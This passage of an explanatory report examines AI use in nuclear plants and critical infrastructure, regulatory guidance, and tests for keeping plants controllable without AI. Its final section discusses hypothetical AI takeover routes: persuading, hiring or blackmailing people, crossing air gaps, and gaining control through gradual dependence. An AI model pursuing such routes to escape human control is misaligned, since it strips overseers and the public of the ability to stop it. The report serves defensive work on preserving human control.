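This argument is convincing for remote attackers, and becomes stronger as AI makes remote attacks cheaper. It is much weaker for a supplier or maintenance contractor that serves all ten plants, because the attempts would no longer be independent. A technician could carry the same corrupted calibration tool to every site. A plant can reduce this risk by using separate tools and different people for the backup, though this requires more equipment and training. Without that separation, the plant's protection against insiders and suppliers could be much closer to a factor of two than to 100.

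## How far has AI been let into plant control?

At the end of 2026, staff at most US nuclear plants use AI to help search and prepare documents, but it does not run their reactors. Researchers have let an AI model adjust the power of a university research reactor, with the reactor's ordinary safety system able to override it. There appears to be no public example of AI deciding when to trip a power reactor.

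| Task | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | NIVA, an assistant offered to all US plants | In use |
| Diagnosing faults for operators | PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory | Not in any commercial nuclear plant as of April 2025 |
| Adjusting reactor power | A learning model at Purdue University's PUR-1 reactor | Experiment |
| Tripping the reactor or starting emergency cooling | No public example | None |

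### Paperwork and advice

In November 2024 the company Atomic Canyon announced that it had installed a document system at Diablo Canyon in California, reportedly the first generative AI on site at a US nuclear plant. The plant uses AI to help it comply with regulations, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), and some lawmakers want more safeguards for future uses.

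In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon offered its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the whole US nuclear fleet, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. One part of it answers questions about regulations and industry guidance, and another finds reports of similar problems at other plants. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry bodies helped develop and validate it.

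Most of the country's 94 reactors have adopted AI in some form, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article adds that NIVA and models from a competitor, Nuclearn, give their output to people and are kept well away from plant operations. NIVA's developers are also working on a troubleshooting assistant, which would bring NIVA closer to the equipment because a wrong suggestion about a pump could lead technicians to repair the wrong part.

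PRO-AID is closer still, since it monitors equipment in real time. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a diagnostic program that identifies faults using plant data and physics-based models. A second program puts that reasoning into a fixed structure, which limits the output of the language model that explains the fault to operators. The design is sensible because the language model does not make the diagnosis. PRO-AID's developers say the structure eliminates invented answers, but a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis could still mislead a crew.

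Richard Vilim, a senior engineer at Argonne, expects such tools to let utilities monitor several plants from one place and not replace some retiring workers, Slashdot reported in April 2025. This could affect manual backups even if the AI never sends a command. The NRC's method for testing manual actions is based on the smallest crew the license allows, so a plant that used AI to justify a smaller crew would have to show that the crew could still act in time without the AI.

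### Letting a model move a control rod

For decades, automatic controllers have adjusted reactor power by following fixed rules. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) announced an experiment with a controller that had learned its behavior. The team linked PUR-1, a low-power research reactor in Indiana, to computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia.

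The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic control loop. It then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error, and ran it inside a simulation of the reactor. The system calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor in Indiana, where nobody had to move the rod by hand. The reactor's own safety controls could override the remote commands throughout.

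This is evidence that a learned controller can hold a reactor's power steady remotely. It is much weaker evidence that one could run a power plant, because a low-power reactor has little decay heat and so is fairly easy to make safe.

More trials are coming. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) describes a project to validate "semi-autonomous control" at PUR-1, using algorithms trained on physics models and live data from the reactor. Microsoft has committed $60 million to joint work with the US Department of Energy, including work on automating reactor control (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*).

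### What nuclear regulators say

The most complete joint statement by regulators is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from Canada's CNSC, Britain's ONR and the US NRC. It sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts.

| | People can check the output before anyone uses it | People may have too little time to check |
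|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: helping to design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: control and protection algorithms |

In region 4, either the AI has to work or something more robust has to make up for its failure. The regulators suggest pairing AI with the simplest technology that can stop its mistakes from causing harm. For example, a conventional circuit could limit the AI's commands to a range that is always safe. They say the consequences of failure in some uses may be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify.

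They also say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This seems too strong for a model that stops learning once a plant installs it. The statistical test described earlier would work on such a model too, though engineers would have to repeat the whole test each time they retrained the model. A model is also likely to have the least training data for rare accidents.

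If nobody can justify a failure rate for the AI, the cautious assumption is that it fails whenever the plant needs it. In the earlier example of a plant with one relevant disturbance every ten years, the backup would then have to fail no more than once in 100,000 demands. A plant with a backup that good would gain little from putting AI in its protection system.

AI can also affect safety from outside the safety systems. The regulators imagine an AI tool that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip may force the protection system to shut down the reactor. By the NRC's formula for Westinghouse plants, doubling the number of automatic scrams from one every two years to one a year would double the risk from failed trips:

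1 × 0.000021 × 0.047 ≈ 10⁻⁶ per year

This is still only a tenth of the NRC's limit. The protection system could compensate for the mistake, but a tool that seemed unrelated to safety would have doubled one of the plant's risks.

The joint paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and newer statements have not settled the hard cases. An NRC page updated in November 2026 describes an October 2024 review of the agency's regulations and more than 500 of its guides. The review found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. This means that the ordinary rules apply, not that the NRC has approved AI in safety systems. A protection system containing AI would still normally need the independent displays and manual controls described in point 4.

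The NRC is working with French and German organizations on practical ways to use AI in regulation, but their project concerns language tools that analyze documents such as event reports.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) summary of its 2025 report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, likewise describes adoption as being in its "nascent stages", with pilot projects and limited deployment. The report describes gaps that the industry must close before AI can move from research into operation. The agency has also scheduled a *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations* in Vienna for November 30 to December 4, 2026. The meeting's information sheet lists the safety classification of AI and AI-supported autonomous operation among the topics for discussion.

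Regulators are also preparing to review AI. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports on an exercise in which experts developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. The exercise should help regulators find gaps before they receive a real application, but it does not approve any AI for use.

### Advice on safety decisions and human fallback

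Cybersecurity agencies have been blunter. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA in the US, advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance covers the computers that control physical equipment in any industry.

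The agencies' reasons include invented answers, behavior that drifts as conditions change, and decisions that are hard to explain. They recommend limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI, and to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

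The agencies note in their guidance that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to take over when it fails. They recommend training these people to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. They also suggest that buyers negotiate the right to switch off AI features, since some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work.

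All of this advice is voluntary. Some industrial controllers already run small predictive models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and keeping equipment in a known safe state, so other industries may use machine learning closer to safety functions than nuclear plants do.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if its makers intend it as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. Makers must design such systems so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The Act set these duties to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

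A stop button for the AI is useful but does not necessarily make the plant safe. If AI were controlling a reactor's cooling, operators would need another way to keep the pumps running after switching the AI off.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires organizations that use AI to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, to develop a risk management policy that takes account of recognized standards. The policy could include manual controls, but a policy does not guarantee that those controls exist or work. The law is unlikely to matter much for reactors, because Montana has no nuclear power plants and the federal government regulates nuclear safety.

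### Small reactors that people run from a distance

The pressure to automate is strongest for small reactors, because a full crew at each one would make its electricity expensive. Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* predicts that one control center will operate many of them remotely.

Remote operation does not require AI. The CNSC, ONR and NRC paper distinguishes automation, which follows rules set in advance, from autonomy, which can respond to situations it was not programmed for. A small reactor could shut down using simple trip circuits and cool passively without any AI.

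Those local provisions matter because the link to the control center will sometimes fail. If it worked 99.9 percent of the time, each reactor would still be out of contact for almost nine hours a year. A shared center could also send the same wrong command to every reactor it controlled, so each site needs protection that the center cannot switch off.

US rules are becoming more flexible for such designs. The NRC's 2024 proposal for Part 53 would have allowed a simpler operator license at reactors whose safety did not depend on human action. Those operators would still have needed the ability to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they worked. In May 2026 the agency also proposed Part 57, a set of rules for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks.

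A separate final rule lets applicants rely on earlier approvals by the Department of Energy or the military, according to the NRC. Applicants must show how the earlier approval satisfies NRC rules and account for any changes to the design or its use. The rule avoids repeating good work, but a control system that was acceptable at a closely watched demonstration reactor might not be acceptable at an unstaffed commercial one, so how reviewers treat that change will matter a great deal.

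The NRC's July 2026 proposal would go further by letting applicants suggest their own risk-informed criteria in place of some detailed requirements. A case for fewer manual controls would be much stronger if it were based on passive cooling rather than on the reliability of an AI model.

### The indirect route into the safety system

AI can affect a protection system without being part of it, by helping people design, maintain or review it. The joint paper puts this in region 3.

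*Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) reports that Nuclearn's model solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant. The claim seems to come from the company, so it is weak evidence of how well the model works. But auxiliary feedwater is one of the main ways to remove decay heat, so the model's advice was close to a safety function.

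AI is also entering operator training. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are building AI into simulators. Plants also use simulators to validate manual actions, so a simulator error could also weaken the human backup.

There is much less evidence about protection software itself, and none of these examples involves AI writing or testing the code of a working protection system. Nuclear standards already cover the software tools engineers use to develop safety systems. The regulators suggest asking whether a tool could introduce or miss a fault, and whether people can verify its output by other means. An AI assistant could introduce a fault when writing code or miss one when reviewing it.

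Human checking helps only if people keep doing it properly, and the regulators warn that people may come to trust an AI system so completely that they stop checking it. Even a partial drop in care can outweigh the benefit of a better draft. In a hypothetical case, if an engineer's draft procedure contains ten mistakes and reviewers catch 90 percent of them, one remains. If an AI draft contains only five, but reviewers catch just 60 percent because it reads well and is usually right, two remain.

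Applicants and regulators could eventually both use AI in safety reviews. Microsoft's project with the Department of Energy aims to reduce licensing paperwork, and the NRC has studied machine learning for planning inspections and language models for analyzing regulatory documents. If both sides used similar models, they might overlook the same mistake, as the studies of correlated errors suggest. A reviewer who worked through the most important parts of the safety case without AI would be a more independent check.

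## What would keeping a critical plant controllable without AI require?

A critical plant stays controllable without AI if people can bring it to a safe state using controls and readings that no AI system can alter. Nuclear practice shows much of what this takes, but stopping a reactor is nearly always the safe choice, while many other plants would also need a way to keep running.

A plant controlled without AI can still use automation. A relay that stops an overheating pump follows a fixed rule, and a plant could keep thousands of such devices working while its AI systems were off.

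### Eight tests for a plant

Nuclear practice suggests eight requirements that a plant's staff or an inspector could check.

1. **Safe state.** Staff can describe it in measurements, such as a pressure or a flow, and know how long the plant can stay there.
2. **One command.** A single control brings the plant to that state.
3. **Late connection.** The command enters the circuit after any equipment that an AI can influence. It works when that equipment is dead and also when it is sending wrong commands.
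4. **Separate readings.** Staff can confirm the safe state using sensors and displays that the AI system does not share.
5. **Measured time.** The slowest crew finishes before harm occurs, with enough time left to correct a mistake.
6. **Trained people.** The plant employs enough people to run it without AI for as long as necessary, and they have practiced.
7. **Regular tests.** Staff use the real control on the real equipment at set intervals, with every AI system disconnected.
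8. **Separate tools and suppliers.** Nobody who maintains the AI system can also change the backup's design, calibration or instructions, and neither can the AI.

It can be hard to tell which equipment an AI can influence. CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to list every AI component and everything that relies on one. The list should also include equipment whose software or settings an AI helped to write. As engineers use AI for more of this work, it becomes much easier to rule out AI influence on a plain wired switch than on a programmable controller.

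### Applying the tests to a water works

Suppose a plant treats 40,000 cubic meters of river water a day for about 100,000 people. Chemicals make the dirt clump together, filters remove it, and chlorine disinfects the water in a contact tank. Pumps then lift the water into raised tanks, which supply the town by gravity. An AI system sets the chemical doses and schedules the pumps. The plant has five operators and nobody on site at night.

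| Requirement | What the plant has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | It can stop for 12 hours, but has no plan for running without AI | Partial |
| One command | A wall switch stops all the pumps | Pass |
| Late connection | The switch cuts the power to the pump motors | Pass |
| Separate readings | The AI and the operators use the same sensors | Fail |
| Measured time | Operators are fast enough by day but not at night | Partial |
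| Trained people | Five operators, all certified | Fail |
| Regular tests | A monthly stop, but no practice running without AI | Partial |
| Separate tools and suppliers | One contractor maintains the AI and calibrates the sensors | Fail |

Stopping a water treatment plant is safe only while its raised tanks hold water. If they store 20,000 cubic meters, the water lasts 12 hours at normal use. After that, homes, hospitals and firefighters have no water. The plant therefore needs a second safe state, in which it keeps making enough clean water for essential uses.

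The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance on disconnecting vital systems during a cyberattack, describes how to define that state. The operator identifies its most critical customers and sets a service target based on their needs. If this town could manage on 16,000 cubic meters a day, the tanks would last 30 hours, and the plant could then run at that rate with operators setting the doses by hand.

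The wall switch passes because it cuts the current to the motors, much like a manual reactor trip. Some regulators already ask for something similar. The *Wisconsin Administrative Code*, for example, includes "manual override of all treatment plant operations and functions" in a list of safeguards that also covers unattended operation. But a touchscreen button could arguably meet that wording even if it sent its command through the same controllers that the AI adjusts.

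The Wisconsin list also includes alarms for chemical doses outside the desired range and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of chlorine and cloudiness. At this plant, a faulty or falsified sensor would mislead both the AI and the operators. A second sensor wired to a simple meter would fix most of this problem, and operators could check both sensors against a handheld test kit.

The time limit comes from the contact tank. If it holds 1,000 cubic meters, water takes 36 minutes on average to pass through at full flow, but some takes a shorter path and might arrive in 18. Suppose an alarm sounds two minutes after badly dosed water enters the tank, and an operator needs eight minutes to confirm the problem and one to reach the switch. Adding five minutes to recover from a mistake gives

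2 + 8 + 1 + 5 = 16 minutes

which just fits. At night, a standby operator who lives half an hour away would arrive far too late. A relay could instead stop the pumps whenever the separate sensor passed a limit. This is a good place for automation because a false alarm does little harm while the tanks are supplying the town.

Staffing is a bigger problem. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that the Australian guidance sets a target of three months for running essential services while completely disconnected. Keeping two people on site around the clock would require

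2 × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours a week = 8.4

or at least nine operators, before allowing for illness and vacations. The American Water Works Association supports mandatory certification for the people in charge of water plants, according to AWWA (2025). Certification is useful, but it cannot make up for four missing people. If each cost $100,000 a year, hiring them would add about 2.7 cents to the cost of each cubic meter of water.

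Chemicals could run short too. A 30-day stock of chlorine would last 75 days at the reduced flow, about two weeks short of the target. The plant could order more, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators would compete for chemicals, fuel and contractors during a crisis.

The water works can be tested more easily than a reactor. Stopping it for an hour uses only about 8 percent of the stored water, so staff can test the real switch every month. They also need to practice running the plant with every AI system disconnected at once. The Australian guidance recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some of them may miss dependencies between them. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan.

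The last failure, and the easiest to overlook, is that if the AI system wrote the guide to setting doses by hand, operators would still be following its advice after switching it off. A chemist can check the guide with a jar test, stirring different doses into samples of river water to see which sample clears best. Someone other than the AI contractor should also calibrate the backup sensors, so that no single party can tamper with both systems.

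### Why the nuclear model does not fit everywhere

A reactor can stop safely because other power plants meet the demand for electricity and because it has its own emergency cooling. Nothing comparable can replace a whole power grid if it shuts down. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series whose authors speak for themselves, cites as many as 90 deaths in the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and some 700 in the 2021 Texas power failure.

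These deaths are a serious problem for proposals that rely on a stop switch. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) wants all large-scale power generation and distribution to have a rapid physical shutdown that people control and that no cyberattack alone can bypass. This could deprive an out-of-control AI of electricity. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it could also cause a catastrophe, and therefore wants governments to prepare food, medicine and backup power so that leaders would dare to use the shutdown.

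Gruetzemacher also compares automatic circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control to a reactor scram. The comparison works for the speed of the response but not for the consequences, because a scram leaves the rest of society's electricity running. A better backup for a grid would be conventional automatic control that could keep hospitals, water works and other essential users supplied. People could not balance supply and demand by hand every second, but conventional automation could do it without AI.

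Isolation also has drawbacks. According to the Australian guidance, disconnected systems miss security updates, and staff have to move data on portable drives that may carry malicious code. Complete physical isolation may be impossible for a grid or pipeline that spans hundreds of kilometers and relies on a phone company's lines. In that case, the guidance recommends treating those lines as hostile and encrypting the traffic with separate devices.

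Plants can also outgrow their fallback. The MIRI essay gives the example of Google, which in 2016 used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent. Suppose a data center has 10 megawatts of power for cooling and needs all of it under conventional control. With AI it needs only six, so the owner adds two-thirds more servers to use the rest. If the AI then has to be off, conventional control needs

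10 × 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 16.7 megawatts

but still has only 10. The old controls may work perfectly and yet be able to cool only 60 percent of the servers. The owner could prepare by deciding in advance which servers to switch off, but customers might not accept losing them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access to turn off an AI system, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallbacks, experienced staff and tested procedures make turning the system off less disruptive.

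Nuclear plants maintain such arrangements partly because a regulator can refuse to license a plant without them. Few other industries face a similar check on their use of AI. The US version of CI Fortify, which began in May 2026, is not binding, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). The law firm expects companies to find it hard to ignore after an incident, which may encourage some to prepare. But a company that cuts its backup staff to save money could go years without having to justify the decision.

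### Could human-run controls prevent an AI takeover?

Some writers see human-run infrastructure as a safeguard against AI systems that try to take power from people. In a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that keeping AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure is more useful than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. The best argument for this is that software needs electricity, chips and repairs, so people who control them can limit what it does.

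It is uncertain how long that would remain true. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when AI systems could maintain and expand their own power plants, factories and mines without human labor. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20.

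But AI could take over the decisions much earlier. Lee accepts that an AI might one day run a society in which people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work, though he hopes they would refuse. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that workers can restrain the powerful by withdrawing their labor. Operators keep that power if they can run a plant themselves, but they may lose much of it if they depend on an AI to tell them which valve to turn, even with a person at every control.

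In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of the think tank RAND argue for physical safeguards on the grounds that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics and computation. Safeguards based on these limits might not be perfect, but they could delay an attack and make it easier to detect. A hardwired switch fits this approach well because an AI with no connection to the switch's circuit cannot send commands through it, however intelligent the AI is.

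The obvious objection is that a capable AI would work through people instead. Readers of Lee's newsletter suggest it could earn money online and hire helpers, or blackmail someone. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities and no bodies could still outnumber people and command more resources. Lee answers that building an army would require permits, factories and a large workforce, so someone would notice. That answer is reasonable for an army but weaker for a single plant, where two or three helpers might be enough.

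Vermeer and Heitzenrater respond that persuasion is unreliable and risks exposing the attacker, especially if several people have to approve an action. If an AI had a 30 percent chance of persuading any one person, its chance of separately persuading three would be

0.3³ = 2.7 percent

People who approve an action can share a weakness, just as machines can. If one in ten attempts to deceive them used a false reading that convinced all of them, at least 10 percent of attempts would succeed, however many people had to approve. Separate readings therefore protect the approval process as well as the plant.

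*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* is more pessimistic than the RAND work it replies to. It points out that Stuxnet crossed an air gap and that the world has far too much vulnerable equipment to protect quickly. It still favors giving fewer people access to vital infrastructure controls and ensuring that an AI would have to persuade more of them.

That advice conflicts with the need for plenty of trained operators, but a plant could require more people for some commands than for others. At the water works, any operator could stop the pumps, but returning control to the AI would take two people. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar two-person rule for restarting power systems. A grid might also need several people to approve a shutdown, because an unwarranted one could kill people.

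A harder objection, from the MIRI essay, is that an AI might not need to trick anyone. People would give it control because it worked well, and companies that insisted on checking its decisions would lose to those that did not. Each improvement would make the AI more difficult to remove. By the time people had a good reason to use their manual controls, they might have let the controls decay or be unwilling to accept the disruption of switching to them.

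This argument is persuasive for businesses like the essay's two trading firms, where the one that follows its AI without checking can make far more trades. It applies less to a water works, which usually has no local competitor and could keep four extra operators for a few cents per cubic meter. A rule for every plant would also prevent any of them from gaining by cutting its backup. But rules and wiring cannot make people use a switch while the AI appears to be working well.

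Other people worry more about losing the benefits of automation. One of Lee's readers calls his proposal a roadblock that would sacrifice large productivity gains, and would rather make AI safe enough to trust. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) argues that AI can make infrastructure more resilient if people limit its autonomy and match their oversight to the task. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, also sees "tremendous promise" in AI for industrial operations but calls for vigilance.

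The benefits of AI control could be large, judging by how sharply digital feedwater controls reduced scrams at one utility's reactors, though those controls did not need AI. A plant can usually keep such benefits and remain controllable without AI, with less conflict than it might seem, by running the AI every day and holding the independent controls in reserve.

Using AI and staying able to work without it conflict during practice. The MIRI essay describes a hypothetical hospital where AI raises the number of lives saved from 100 a week to 200. Turning the AI off for a one-day drill would mean about 14 fewer lives saved. The hospital could practice on simulated patients or in one department at a time, but staff might not discover that two departments relied on the same AI system until both lost it.
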